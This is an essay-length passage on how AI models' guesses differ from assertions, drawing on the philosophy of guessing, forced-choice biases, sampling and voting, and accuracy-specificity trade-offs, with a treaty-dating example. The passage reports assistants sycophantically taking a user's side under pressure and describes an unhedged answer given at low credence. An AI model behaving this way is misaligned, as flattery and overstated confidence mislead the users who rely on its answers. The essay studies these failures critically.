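The request for a best guess is the easiest case, at least when the model replies with just a year. If the model instead replies, "It was 1921. The treaty series prints the text with that date," it has asserted the date, although the historian asked only for a guess. So even an explicit request for a guess doesn't determine whether the reply is a guess or an assertion.

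Someone who is made to answer yes or no may or may not be vouching for the answer. A witness who has to answer a lawyer's question with yes or no is still testifying and can face serious consequences for a false answer, while a player in a guessing game risks nothing by being wrong. The historian could be asking the model for either an assertion or a guess, and unless she makes clear which, she won't know how to take its "No".

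A forced yes or no can also fail to reflect the model's view. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, gave ten frontier models moral dilemmas, asking sometimes whether they approved of an action and sometimes whether they opposed it. A consistent respondent who says yes to one question should say no to the other. Huang also changed the order of the options and replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels, which made it possible to separate bias towards a word from bias towards a position and bias towards affirming. On a scale where 1 is the largest possible bias, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning had a bias of 0.70 towards the word "no" and 0.21 towards the option printed last. GPT-5.6-Luna had almost no bias towards either word, but a bias of 0.42 towards the affirmative verdict, however it was labelled. If similar biases affected a question about a date,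 the historian might get "No" from a model that simply favours the word.

The answer "1918" shows why the setting is a poor guide for someone who relies on a model's answers. Horowitz would call that answer a guess, which is harmless in a theory of accuracy. But "give one year" only specifies the format here. Nobody would take the answer as a mere pick, and the model could easily defend it. A historian who treated it as cautiously as the treaty date would disregard good information.

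The unhedged answer "1921" shows why the speaker's state is also a poor guide to whether an answer is a guess. The model's credence of 0.40 is too low to count as knowledge, but its answer doesn't indicate this, even though the user left it free to express doubt. The answer is therefore a bad assertion. Training may well have pushed the model towards answering, as Kalai and colleagues argue, but the user can't see that. A shop assistant who invents a delivery date misleads the customer even if a manager has forbidden the words "I don't know".

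The commitment an answer displays is therefore the best test of whether it is a guess or an assertion. The speaker's state determines whether the guess or assertion was proper, and the setting matters to the extent that both sides can see it. Someone who agrees with Mallory that models perform no speech acts can use the same test to decide how to treat an answer.

### Do models notice the difference themselves?

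The test would be of limited use with models that couldn't tell an assertion from other uses of the same words. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, October 2026) used Moore's paradox to examine whether models can tell the difference. The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that it is absurd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", even though both halves could be true. The usual explanation is that asserting something represents the speaker as believing it. If so, the absurdity should disappear when the speaker isn't asserting the sentence.

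The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and eleven models with freely downloadable weights. They wrote 200 simple statements, such as "The side gate is closed", and added one of three endings to each. Adding "but I don't believe that" produced Moore's paradox, adding "but that's okay" produced an ordinary sentence, and adding "but it isn't" produced a contradiction. The models had to say whether a speaker called Robin made sense when sincerely saying each sentence. Overall, like people, they accepted the ordinary sentences most often, the paradoxical ones less often and the contradictions least often. Rewording the paradoxical sentences didn't generally make them more acceptable.

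In the next test, a teacher asks Robin to read a sentence from a worksheet and add a comment. Robin reads "The side gate is closed" and adds "but I don't believe that". When the models reasoned before answering, this context raised acceptance of the paradoxical sentence by 53 percentage points on average, but acceptance of the ordinary sentence by only 6. When they didn't reason first, the increases were 40 and 15 points. The classroom setting again made little difference when Robin disbelieved a statement she hadn't read out. So most of the models' answers depended on whether Robin was asserting the sentence or reading it.

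The models don't seem to have worked this out from the obligations that come with asserting something. In a further experiment, Zheng and colleagues described Robin's evidence and beliefs in twelve situations and had the models rate how likely she was to say various things. In most of the models' ratings, Robin asserts what she believes, even when it goes against her evidence. For example, if inspections show that a glass walkway is safe but Robin can't bring herself to believe it, the models expect her to say that it is unsafe.

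The researchers then gave the models Robin's words and asked which situation she might be in. A model that reasons about speakers should name only situations in which it would expect her to say those words. With reasoning switched on, the models often failed to do this. Depending on the model family, they accepted between 27% and 58% of the situations in which they had earlier ruled out the paradoxical sentence. Their written reasoning suggests that they relied on remembered rules. When the sentence came without a context, 70% of the reasoning traces rejected it by applying such a rule, for example that sincere assertion implies belief, and none worked from Robin's evidence and belief to what she was entitled to assert. Zheng and colleagues caution that such traces may not reflect the computation that produced the answer.

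The study excludes guessing because, according to an appendix, guessing commits a speaker in other ways and would need its own norm. The study's examples of speech without assertion are reading aloud, teasing and slips of the tongue. Reading aloud is easier to distinguish from assertion than guessing is, because someone reading aloud doesn't present the content as her own, while a guesser gives her own answer and can be wrong. So models that recognise reading aloud might still confuse a guess with an assertion. The models also judged Robin's speech, not their own answers.

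### Comparing forced answers with free ones

The model would have said "1918" whether or not anyone demanded a single year. This suggests that we can find out how much a demand contributes to an answer by asking the same question with and without it. Researchers have often done this with opinions, because many tests of models' political and moral views require the model to choose from a short list.

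Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, found that most earlier studies using the Political Compass Test, a multiple-choice quiz, had forced models to pick one of its options. The models they tested gave substantively different answers when they weren't forced to choose, and different answers again to open-ended questions. The answers also depended on how the researchers forced the choice. The models tested are now several generations old.

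More recent results seem to conflict. In *The Neutral Mask* (2026), a model completed 84 open-ended political prompts, and every completion was balanced between perspectives. Studies that use forced choices commonly find that models lean left, and the paper attributes this difference to forced choices making balance impossible. But Huang found consistent views when models stated their decisions on moral dilemmas in free text. A second model transcribed the decisions, which agreed closely with numerical ratings the models had given separately (the median correlation was 0.87). The models' forced answers were also consistent with these views once Huang had cancelled out the format's biases.

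Differences in what the models were free to do explain much of the conflict. Huang let models choose their own words but still asked them for a decision. The prompts in *The Neutral Mask* let the model avoid taking a side. A model can therefore have a fairly stable answer to "Which would you pick?" and still pick nothing when nobody asks it to.

*To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) supports this reading. In tests for social bias, the researchers added a third option, "Prefer not to answer", to questions that had offered only two. The models used it, but the balance between the original options rarely moved by more than five percentage points. Models that still took a side mostly took the one they had favoured when forced to choose.

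Even so, some forced picks may not reflect a real leaning. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) had 24 models compare values such as truthfulness and privacy in pairs. When models could also answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends", they did so in 48.2% to 100% of comparisons, depending on the model. The researchers then ranked each model's values using only the comparisons in which it took a side, and compared this ranking with one based on its forced choices in concrete dilemmas. For a large Llama 3.1 model, the correlation between the two rankings was about 0.7, up from about 0.2 when the abstract comparisons were also forced. Forcing the model to choose had apparently mixed real preferences with many picks that meant little.

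When the models could stay neutral in the dilemmas too, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them. Mahajan and colleagues attribute this to the models rarely taking a side, which left too few choices to rank the values reliably. Forcing a choice is therefore a legitimate way for researchers to bring out weak preferences, as long as nobody mistakes them for strong ones.

An assistant that picks a side under pressure from a user may not stick to it. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026) had a simulated user talk to 13 assistants about 38 contested topics, such as abortion and free will. In one version, the user asked for the assistant's opinion over five turns, pressing it harder each time to pick a side. In the other, the user argued for a position without ever asking for the assistant's opinion. The median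 rate at which assistants simply took the user's side was 50% under direct questioning and 79% in the debates. Most assistants that had seemed to hold opinions when questioned lost them when the user argued. The researchers argue that questionnaires miss this because they record a model's forced pick as its preference.

Researchers also disagree about how forcing affects answers in general. *GYROval* (2026), which introduces a test of cultural values, calls the direction of the effect disputed and contrasts two findings. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that models' survey answers look increasingly random after correction for the order and labelling of the options, while Kabir and colleagues found that models matched the values of particular cultures better without a fixed list of options. These findings may be compatible, because if a list of options adds noise, removing it should make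 any underlying pattern easier to see.

A balanced free answer doesn't prove that a model has no leaning. Nogueira and colleagues note that developers typically train assistants to appear neutral when users ask them directly about controversial subjects. A free answer may reflect that training, just as a forced answer may reflect the format.

If "Which policy is better?" has no true answer, a model pressed to pick one isn't guessing, because no pick could be correct. The treaty does have a date, so the model's answer to the historian may be a guess. If she asks again without demanding a single year and the model answers "1921 or 1922", she learns that it left out 1922 because of the demand. If it answers "1921" again, the demand probably made little difference, but she still can't tell whether the model knows the date or habitually gives only the year it rates most likely.

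## Picking one answer from a list or giving one number

A model that has to name one year can still choose well or badly. In the treaty example, its credences are 0.40 for 1921, 0.30 for 1922, 0.20 for 1923 and 0.10 for 1924. If the historian needs the exact year, "1921" is the best answer. The best answer changes if she asks a yes-or-no question, or if a date close to the right one will do.

### Horowitz's rule for forced choices

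Under Horowitz's rule, a guesser choosing between two propositions may pick either one as long as they don't have a higher credence in the other. Between 1921 and 1922, the model should guess 1921. Horowitz limits the rule to pairs because people with more options may also care how much their answer rules out. For a guesser who cares only about truth, the rule extends easily to longer lists. The model has a higher credence in 1921 than in any of the other three years, so it should also pick 1921 from all four.

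The rule often allows guesses that are probably false, such as "1921". If the historian offered only 1923 and 1924, the model should answer 1923, even though its credence in that year is only 0.20. The rule also allows arbitrary guesses. If the choices were 1930 and 1931, and the model's credence in each were 0, it could name either. So a guess that follows the rule is only as good as the guesser's credences allow, and those credences may be poor.

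Sometimes both options are true, or both are false. Suppose the historian asks the model to choose between "It was signed in 1921" and "It was signed in Geneva", and the model's credence in Geneva is 0.55. Under the rule, the model may guess "Geneva" whatever the facts are. A guesser who couldn't have been wrong deserves no credit, so Horowitz counts a guess for or against someone's accuracy only when exactly one option is true.

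Horowitz shows that assuming exactly one option is true gives the guesser no reason to answer differently. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.25 to the treaty being signed in Geneva in 1921, 0.15 to 1921 but not Geneva, and 0.30 to Geneva but not 1921. The 0.25 counts equally toward both options, so removing it can't change which is more probable.

When a question includes a supposition, the guesser uses its credences conditional on that supposition being true. If the historian asks "Supposing it wasn't 1921, which year was it?", the model divides its other credences by 0.60. That gives 0.50 for 1922, about 0.33 for 1923 and about 0.17 for 1924, so it should say 1922. In Horowitz's scheme, this guess counts only if the treaty wasn't signed in 1921.

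The model would say "1921" whether its credence was 0.40 or 0.90, so a series of choices reveals more about its credence than a single guess does. Horowitz compares guesses about a proposition with guesses about weighted coins. A model with a credence of 0.40 in 1921 should prefer "It was 1921" to "This coin will land heads" when the coin has a 35% chance of heads, but not when it has a 45% chance. *Do credences model guesses?* (Horowitz, 2024) explores the idea that credences are just a way of modelling such dispositions to guess.

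### How sampling changes the guess

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, in a process called sampling. If the treaty model samples years in proportion to its credences, it says "1921" in 40% of runs, "1922" in 30%, and so on. Assume that the credences are well calibrated, so that over many such questions the top year is right 40% of the time, the second 30%, and so on. A model that always picks the top year is then right 40% of the time. A model that samples is right only when the year it draws is also the true one:

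0.40² + 0.30² + 0.20² + 0.10² = 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30

Sampling can never beat always picking the top option in expected accuracy. Its expected accuracy is an average of the credences, weighted by how often the model gives each answer, and an average can't exceed its largest value. The two methods tie only when every option the model might give has the same credence.

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) found a similar loss with real questions. They asked three small open models roughly 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a book or which company made a vehicle. One random sample was right 13.3% of the time on average. Greedy decoding, which takes the most probable piece of text at each step, was right 21.2% of the time, and the most common answer among 1,000 samples was right 22.0% of the time. The gap was much smaller in *Hard or Just Unreached?* (2026),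 which used mathematics and general-knowledge tests. Greedy answers there beat the average single sample by at most 2.8 percentage points and occasionally did slightly worse.

Greedy decoding doesn't always find the most probable complete answer, because a likely first word can lead to unlikely continuations. For long texts, even the most probable answer isn't necessarily the best one. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that choosing the most probable output is the right rule when all outputs except the correct one count as equally bad. That rule suits a question about a treaty's date but not a request for an essay, which could be worded equally well in many ways.

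Developers who can't see a model's probabilities can run it several times and take the most common answer, a method known as self-consistency or majority voting. The winning answer doesn't need a majority. It can win with 40 votes out of 100 if no other answer gets as many. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) analysed 256 attempts by a very small Llama model at each of 500 mathematics problems. A single attempt was right about 27% of the time, while the most common answer was right 45% of the time. The model answered correctly more than half the time on only 20% of the problems, but the right answer still won on many of the others because the wrong answers were scattered.

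Voting settles on the model's most common answer, whether or not it is right. If the treaty dates from 1922, a single sample has a 30% chance of being right, but a large enough vote will almost certainly return 1921. Voting therefore lowers accuracy on every question of this kind where the most common answer is wrong, which is 60% of them with the treaty credences. It still raises overall accuracy from 30% to 40%, because accuracy rises more on the other questions than it falls on these.

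*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) reports this pattern on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Voting over 64 samples raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B, a small Alibaba model, from 34.2% to 36.9%, but on 56.6% of the questions it made a correct answer less likely. Bahuguna then used agreement among the first eight samples to decide which questions needed the full vote, which saved computation but didn't improve accuracy. Voting is still the better choice for someone who needs a single answer, since nobody can tell in advance on which questions it will backfire.

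Voting improves accuracy less for models that are usually right. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared one sample with a vote among eight on the same kind of mathematics problems. Models that reasoned before answering were about 95% accurate with one sample and gained 1.1 percentage points from voting, while those that didn't started lower and gained 3.5. Both groups gained about a quarter of the possible improvement.

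Althoubi also switched reasoning on and off in the same two models. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on, typically by about 13 percentage points. A reasoning model that outputs "1921" in every run may therefore be repeating the same mistake.

A count of answers can misstate a model's credences in other ways too. In *Failure to Mix* (2025), models told to choose between options with set probabilities consistently gave the slightly more likely one. A model that behaved this way with the treaty would answer "1921" every time at a credence of only 0.40. That is good guessing, but the count would suggest certainty. Counts can also understate a model's credence. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) gives the example of a model asked to name a noble gas. The model has to spread its probability over seven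 correct answers, so it may answer "neon" only occasionally even when it is certain that neon is correct.

A model can also favour one answer when it writes and another when it evaluates. Gekhman and colleagues asked Google's Gemma 2 which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. The model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76, apparently because BMW makes an engine called the B58. But a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity ranked "Volvo Buses" first, though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 samples. Across the three models, choosing the sampled answer that the classifier rated highest raised accuracy to 23.7%. So the answer Horowitz's rule selects may depend on how a researcher measures credence.

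### "Which year?" and "Was it 1921?"

The treaty model guesses 1921 when the historian asks for the year, but it should say "No" when she asks "Was it 1921?" It should also say "No" if she asks the same question about each of the other three years, although it is certain that one of the four is right.

Teague argues in *A puzzle about guessing and inquiry* that this is more troubling than it looks. In Dorst and Mandelkern's law-school example, the student has a 38% chance of going to Yale. "Yale" seems a good guess about where he will go, and "No" seems a good guess about whether he will go to Yale. But people often approach a hard question by splitting it into easier ones. A detective who can't work out who did it may ask whether the butler did. Teague argues that this strategy makes sense only if the answer to the smaller question constrains the answer to the larger one. If so, someone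 who guesses "not 1921" shouldn't go on to guess "1921".

One reply, based on Holguín's view of guessing, is that the two guesses don't conflict because they answer different questions. Teague objects that the two questions share a possible answer, so someone who guesses 1921 when asked for the year has apparently also guessed yes to "Was it 1921?"

Dorst and Mandelkern add that a question can remain under discussion after it has been answered. If the model has just guessed 1921 and the historian asks "So was it 1921?", "Yes" sounds natural because the question is still which year is most likely. This explains why people rarely notice the conflict, but not why splitting up a question works.

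A defender could also say that people don't notice how their guesses depend on the question. Teague finds this implausible when the speaker states both questions aloud. For example, "My best guess is that it wasn't 1921, but I wonder whether it was 1921, 1922, 1923 or 1924" still sounds wrong. Teague allows that a weaker kind of guess may be exempt because it is a mere pick, as when someone calls heads and still wonders how the coin landed. But he doesn't think this solves the problem for best guesses, and he offers no solution of his own.

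The treaty example gives a partial answer. Suppose the model guesses "No" to "Was it 1921?", crosses that year off and picks 1922, the most likely year left. It will be right 30% of the time instead of 40%. If it crossed off a year for every "No", it would have none left. Splitting up a question is useful when the smaller question leads to evidence, such as when it sends the historian to the box of papers for 1921. A guess adds no evidence, so it gives her no reason to rule out a year. This doesn't explain why Teague's sentence sounds wrong, but it is a reason for developers not to build a chain of forced yes-or-no answers in which each one removes an option.

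It also affects how to read tests of consistency. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, rewrote 11,842 exam questions as multiple-choice, true-or-false, fill-in-the-blank and open questions. GLM4-9B, a small open model, got 12.08% of its test items right in all four formats. Training on all the formats raised this to 19.61%. Some of the failures may occur even when a model's credences are consistent. If the treaty dates from 1921, the example model gets the multiple-choice question right but wrongly marks "The treaty dates from 1921" as false, without any change in its credences.

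A list of options can also supply information. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) gave 11 models the same GPQA Diamond questions with and without the answer options. Average accuracy fell from 66% with the options to 51% without them. We would expect a drop even from a perfectly consistent guesser. If the historian offers only 1921 and 1924 and the model assumes that one of them is right, its credence in 1921 rises from 0.40 to 0.80.

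Other inconsistencies are harder to excuse. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) asked models to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right answer, and then to answer it. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.31 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.13. But consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy. In a separate medical test, models that were more consistent overall also tended to repeat more of the mistakes physicians had identified.

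Newer models may be more consistent. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tested models for conflicts, such as giving an event a 60% probability and then refusing a favourable bet on it, and found far fewer in the most capable models. The weaker models sometimes seemed to have a single underlying degree of confidence that they converted into different numbers depending on the question.

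### When a close answer is good enough

If the historian only wants to place the treaty on a timeline, she may prefer an answer that is probably a year off to one that is more often exact but sometimes three years off. In that case she wants an estimate, and the best estimate depends on how she measures error. The table shows each answer's expected results, according to the model's credences.

| Answer | Chance of being wrong | Average error in years | Average squared error |
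|---|---|---|---|
| 1921 | 0.60 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 1922 | 0.70 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 1923 | 0.80 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| 1924 | 0.90 | 2.0 | 5.0 |

The most probable value, called the mode, is best if only an exact hit counts. Here it is 1921.

If the penalty for an error grows in proportion to its size, the best answer is the median, the point that splits the credence in half. Moving the answer from 1921 to 1922 brings it a year closer to the truth with probability 0.60 and takes it a year further away with probability 0.40, so the move reduces the expected error. Moving on to 1923 helps with probability 0.30 and hurts with probability 0.70, so the model should stop at 1922.

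The mean is best if the penalty grows with the square of the error, so that a three-year error is nine times as bad as a one-year error. The mean is the sum of each year multiplied by its credence. Counting from 1921, this gives 0.30 × 1 + 0.20 × 2 + 0.10 × 3 = 1, so the mean is also 1922. Because squaring penalises large errors heavily, remote possibilities shift the mean more than the median. If the model moved its 0.10 from 1924 to 1974, the median would still be 1922 but the mean would rise to 1927.

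Errors in one direction may also be worse than errors in the other. Suppose an archive must keep the treaty file closed for a century after signing, and that opening it a year early is four times as bad as opening it a year late. The best answer is then 1923, the earliest year by which the model has at least 80% credence that the treaty had been signed. *Bayesian forecasting of many count-valued time series* (2018) gives the general rule for such unequal penalties, along with those for the mean, median and mode. It also describes scoring only exact hits as rarely relevant in practice. That is reasonable for sales forecasts, but exact-hit scoring suits a catalogue date, which is either correct or not.

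A questioner who doesn't say how she will measure error may reward the wrong answer. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, showed this with a simulated asset whose value changed sharply from day to day. A statistician who knew how the simulation worked forecast the mean each day, while a pessimist always forecast 0.05. The pessimist's average absolute error was 0.96, slightly lower than the statistician's 0.97. If the statistician had known about this measure and forecast the median instead, her error would have been 0.86. Gneiting concludes that one should either tell forecasters how their answers will be scored or ask for a specific quantity, such as the mean.

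The same applies to prompts. "Give one year" leaves unclear whether the model should try to get the year exactly right or keep its error small. The historian could instead write "Give the single most likely year" or "Give the year that keeps the average error smallest". A developer who has collected many answers to the same question can choose afterwards by taking their mode, median or mean.

A good estimate can be a value the estimator knows is wrong. Horowitz quotes Richard Jeffrey's remark that 2.4 may be an eminently reasonable estimate of how many children someone has, but would be a ridiculous guess. The same can happen with whole numbers. Suppose new evidence shows that the two states signed nothing in 1922, and the model now divides its credence equally between 1921 and 1923. Its best estimate by squared error is still 1922, which is certain to be exactly one year off. That is close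 enough for the timeline, but a historian who took it for a guess would look for the treaty in the 1922 box, where it can't be.

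## Choosing how specific a guess should be

So far the historian has asked for a single year, and the model has only had to choose which one. If she asks "When do you think they signed it?", it must also choose how many years to name. By the model's credences, "1921" has a 0.40 chance of being right and "1921 or 1922" has a 0.70 chance. "Some time from 1921 to 1924" can't be wrong, but it rules out none of the candidate years. Several philosophers treat this choice as a trade-off between accuracy (the chance that a guess is true) and specificity (the share of possible answers it rules out).

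### Which guesses sound right

Dorst and Mandelkern begin with the example of Latif, who has offers from four law schools. Of past applicants with the same choice, 38% went to Yale, 30% to Harvard, 20% to Stanford and 12% to NYU. If someone asks where Latif will go, it is sensible to answer "Yale", "Yale or Harvard" or "Yale, Harvard or Stanford". But "Harvard", "Yale or Stanford" and "not Yale" all sound wrong.

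Probability alone doesn't explain these judgements. "Yale" is the natural guess, even though "Not Yale" has a 62% chance of being true. "Yale, Stanford or NYU" is slightly more likely to be true than "Yale or Harvard", at 70% against 68%, but it is strange to leave out Harvard. Allowing every guess above some minimum probability wouldn't help either. The minimum would have to be 38% or lower to allow "Yale", and it would then also allow "Harvard or Stanford", at 50%.

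Dorst and Mandelkern propose five constraints, some of which come from Holguín:

- A guess may be improbable, as "Yale" is.
- Whether a guess is acceptable depends on the question as well as the credences, as with "Which year?" and "Was it 1921?"
- A guesser may name any number of options, from one to all of them.
- A guess may not skip a likelier option, so anyone who names Stanford must also name Yale and Harvard.
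- A guess may not add anything irrelevant. "Yale, and it's cold in London today" is a bad answer even on a cold day.

The four years in the treaty example can form fifteen guesses, but only four meet the constraints: "1921", "1921 or 1922", "1921, 1922 or 1923", and all four years. "1922 or 1923" does not meet them, even though its probability of being true, 0.50, is higher than that of "1921".

### A formula for the trade-off

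To explain the constraints, Dorst and Mandelkern suppose that a guesser picks the answer with the highest expected value, where

expected value = P(p) × J^Q(p).

P(p) is the guesser's credence in the guess p, and Q(p) is how specific p is. J, which is at least 1, represents how much the guesser cares about being specific. A true guess is worth J^Q(p), and a false one is worth nothing.

"1921" rules out three of the four years, so its specificity is 3/4. "1921 or 1922" has a specificity of 1/2, the three-year answer 1/4, and the four-year answer 0. If J is 16, a true answer is worth 8 if it names one year, 4 if it names two, 2 if it names three and 1 if it names all four. Multiplying these values by the model's credences gives the last row of the table.

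| J | "1921" | "1921 or 1922" | "1921, 1922 or 1923" | All four years | Best guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 1.00 | All four |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.99 | 1.07 | 1.00 | Three years |
| 4 | 1.13 | 1.40 | 1.27 | 1.00 | Two years |
| 16 | 3.20 | 2.80 | 1.80 | 1.00 | One year |

"1921" is the best answer when J is above about 9.4, "1921 or 1922" when J is between 2.7 and 9.4, and the three-year answer when J is between 1.5 and 2.7. Below 1.5, the model should name all four years. The highest threshold reflects the fact that "1921 or 1922" is 1.75 times as likely to be true as "1921", so the model should name one year only if a correct one-year answer is worth more than 1.75 times as much as a correct two-year answer.

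The constraints follow from the formula. If a guess skips a likelier option, swapping it in for a less likely one raises the chance of being right without making the guess less specific. Adding a remark about the weather in London rules out no further schools, but it gives the guess another way to be false. The two answers to a yes-or-no question are equally specific, so the likelier one is the better guess. As J rises, the best guess narrows from all the options to one. Dorst and Mandelkern prove that every size of guess is best at some value of J, whatever the credences.

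The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a similar rule for belief in 1967. In Dorst and Mandelkern's restatement, an answer's value is its probability minus q/n for each option it leaves open, where n is the number of options and q, between 0 and 1, represents boldness. With four years to choose from, the penalty is at most 0.25 per year. The model's credences in 1921 and 1922 are both higher than that, so including both always raises the answer's value. Even at q = 1, the best answer is "1921 or 1922", so no value of q makes "1921" the best answer. That counts against the rule as an account of guessing, since "1921" is an ordinary guess.

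Dorst and Mandelkern object to how Levi's rule ranks poor answers. If the question is "Was it 1921?", "Yes" is worth 0.40 − q/2, which is negative when q is above 0.8. A contradiction is worth 0, so a guesser that bold would have to rank "It was and it wasn't" above "Yes".

### What sets the weight on specificity

The formula doesn't determine J. Dorst and Mandelkern think that people adjust it from one question to the next and tend to choose a value at which one guess clearly beats the others. This would explain why people dislike guesses that include one option but leave out another that is about equally likely. If Yale and Harvard each had a 40% chance and Stanford and NYU 10% each, "Yale, Harvard or Stanford" would sound bizarre, because "Yale, Harvard or NYU" would be exactly as good at every value of J. "Yale or Harvard" can be worth up to 1.33 times as much as its nearest rival. In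 the treaty example, "1921" can beat its nearest rival by the largest factor, also 1.33, so their suggestion favours the one-year answer.

Dorst and Mandelkern are describing the mental state of guessing more than the speech act, so J isn't meant to capture everything that affects what people say. They count "one of those four" as a permissible guess about Latif because a person's opinion may be no more specific than that, although it would be an odd answer when someone asks for a guess.

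The reply to "Give one year" doesn't reveal the model's J, because the historian has already decided how specific the answer must be. She can instead leave the number of years open and say what she needs, for example the fewest years that together have a 70% chance of including the right one. The model should then answer "1921 or 1922".

### Whether unlikely options should matter

In *Good Guesses as Accuracy-Specificity Tradeoffs*, Skipper keeps the basic idea of a trade-off but rejects the way Dorst and Mandelkern measure specificity. When J is 4, their formula makes "heads" and "heads or tails" equally good guesses about a fair coin, but for a fair die, the same J makes it best to name exactly four numbers. Skipper finds this odd. A bettor who is neutral about risk doesn't care whether she gets $1 for certain, $2 if a fair coin lands heads, or $6 if a fair die lands on one. There should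 similarly be a neutral way of guessing, on which every guess is equally good whenever all the options are equally likely.

Skipper's other objection is that adding options hardly anyone takes seriously can change which guess is best. Suppose Tiger Woods has a 98% chance of winning a golf tournament, Phil Mickelson has 1%, and the other players share the remaining 1%. If there is only one other player, "Woods" is a better guess than "Woods or Mickelson" for any J above 1.03. But for any J, however high, "Woods or Mickelson" becomes the better guess if enough players share that last 1%.

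The effect is large in the treaty example. Suppose the model spreads the 0.10 it gave to 1924 evenly over the ten years from 1924 to 1933. Its credences in 1921 and 1922 haven't changed, but J must now exceed about 1,400, instead of 9.4, for "1921" to beat "1921 or 1922". The threshold rises because ruling out one more year of thirteen adds much less to a guess's specificity than ruling out one more of four.

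Skipper's alternative measures specificity as log(n/c), where n is the number of options and c is the number that the guess leaves open. The value of a guess is then P(p) × J^log(n/c). With natural logarithms, the neutral value of J is e, about 2.72, at which the formula reduces to P(p) × n/c. The four treaty guesses are worth 1.6, 1.4, 1.2 and 1.0, so a neutral guesser says "1921". A neutral guesser can always name just the most likely option, since adding less likely ones lowers the average credence per option named. The model would prefer "1921 or 1922" only if it were a little more cautious, with J between about 1.86 and 2.24. These limits stay the same if the model spreads its remaining credence over more years.

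The drawback of the new formula is that guessers can no longer always name as many options as they like. Skipper imagines a race in which Ajax has a 50% chance of winning, Benji 26% and Cody 24%. "Ajax or Benji" is never the best guess, because as J rises, "Ajax" overtakes "Ajax, Benji or Cody" before "Ajax or Benji" does. With Ajax still at 50%, "Ajax or Benji" can be the best guess only when Benji's chance reaches about 27.4%. Skipper accepts this result, partly because "Ajax or Benji" would sound odd anyway if Benji and Cody had equal chances.

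Neither side has a decisive argument about the unlikely options. Skipper imagines someone who answers "Woods" when a tournament has three professionals, but switches to "Woods or Mickelson" when a hundred hopeless amateurs replace the third. That seems strange, but Dorst and Mandelkern welcome a similar prediction about Latif, because two favourites stand out more when all their rivals are outsiders. Skipper's measure has a practical advantage for developers, because the number of candidate answers often depends on something arbitrary, such as how many a search returned. It would be awkward if a few more hopeless candidates made the model's guesses vaguer.

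Linnemann and Azhar (2024), in *Better permissible guesses*, avoid the dispute by not using a formula for value. On their account, a guess is permissible unless some other guess is at least as good in both accuracy and specificity and better in one of them. "1921 or 1923" fails this test because "1921 or 1922" is equally specific and more likely to be true. The same four treaty guesses pass as before. Economists and engineers call the set of options that pass such a test a Pareto front. Finding it doesn't require a value for J or an exact measure of specificity, only the assumption that a guess that names fewer years is more specific.

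This account gives less guidance on which of the four guesses to choose. Linnemann and Azhar suggest looking at how much each gain in specificity lowers accuracy. Cutting the answer from four years to three lowers the model's accuracy by 0.10, cutting it to two lowers it by another 0.20, and cutting it to one by another 0.30. A historian who can tolerate a loss of 0.20 but not 0.30 would stop at "1921 or 1922". She may find this easier to decide than a value for J. Linnemann and Azhar also consider how a guesser can improve the credences behind a guess. Someone who has no idea how many penguins would fit in a kitchen can do better by guessing how many fit in a shoebox, how many shoeboxes fit in a moving box and how many moving boxes fit in the kitchen, and then multiplying.

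### What people guess about coloured balls

Quillien, Bramley and Lucas (2025), in *Lossy encoding of distributions in judgment under uncertainty*, tested these ideas with pictures of boxes. Each box held 12 balls in four colours, in varying proportions, and someone was about to draw a ball at random. In two similar studies, 38 and 39 participants rated four guesses about the ball's colour for each box. The first guess named the most common colour, the next named the two most common, and so on up to all four.

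About half of the participants rated guesses only by how likely they were to be true, so they gave the highest rating to naming all four colours. Across all participants, the best-fitting value of J was 1, which gives specificity no weight. Quillien and colleagues suspect that, because rating guesses is an unnatural task, people fell back on probability, the only standard they had an explicit concept for.

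In the next study, 64 participants made their own guesses about 13 boxes. They completed the sentence "The ball drawn from the box will probably be:" by clicking on as many colours as they liked. In 98% of their guesses, they didn't name a colour while leaving out a more common one, compared with an expected 41% from random clicking. Almost everyone named only one colour when it accounted for nine of the 12 balls, and the most popular answer was all four colours when they were equally common. One box had five balls of one colour, four of another, two of a third and one of the last, which is close to the model's credences in the four years. The vast majority of guesses about this box included the two most common colours.

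Dorst and Mandelkern's formula predicted these choices well. The correlation between the predicted and actual shares of people making each guess was 0.93, compared with 0.43 for a theory on which people care only about being right. The best-fitting J was about 3, in a version of the formula that also allowed for people exaggerating the differences between the colours. At that value, the formula gives "1921 or 1922" for the treaty. But contrary to Dorst and Mandelkern's suggestion, people don't seem to choose J so that one guess stands out. When Quillien and colleagues added the assumption that they do, the formula predicted too strong a preference for short guesses.

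Their own theory did slightly better, with a correlation of 0.96. It treats a guess as a summary of the speaker's credences. A listener who hears "red or green" will assume that red and green are equally likely and that each is more likely than the colours left out. The best guess is the one that brings the listener's credences closest to the speaker's. The researchers measure closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to quantify how far one probability distribution is from another.

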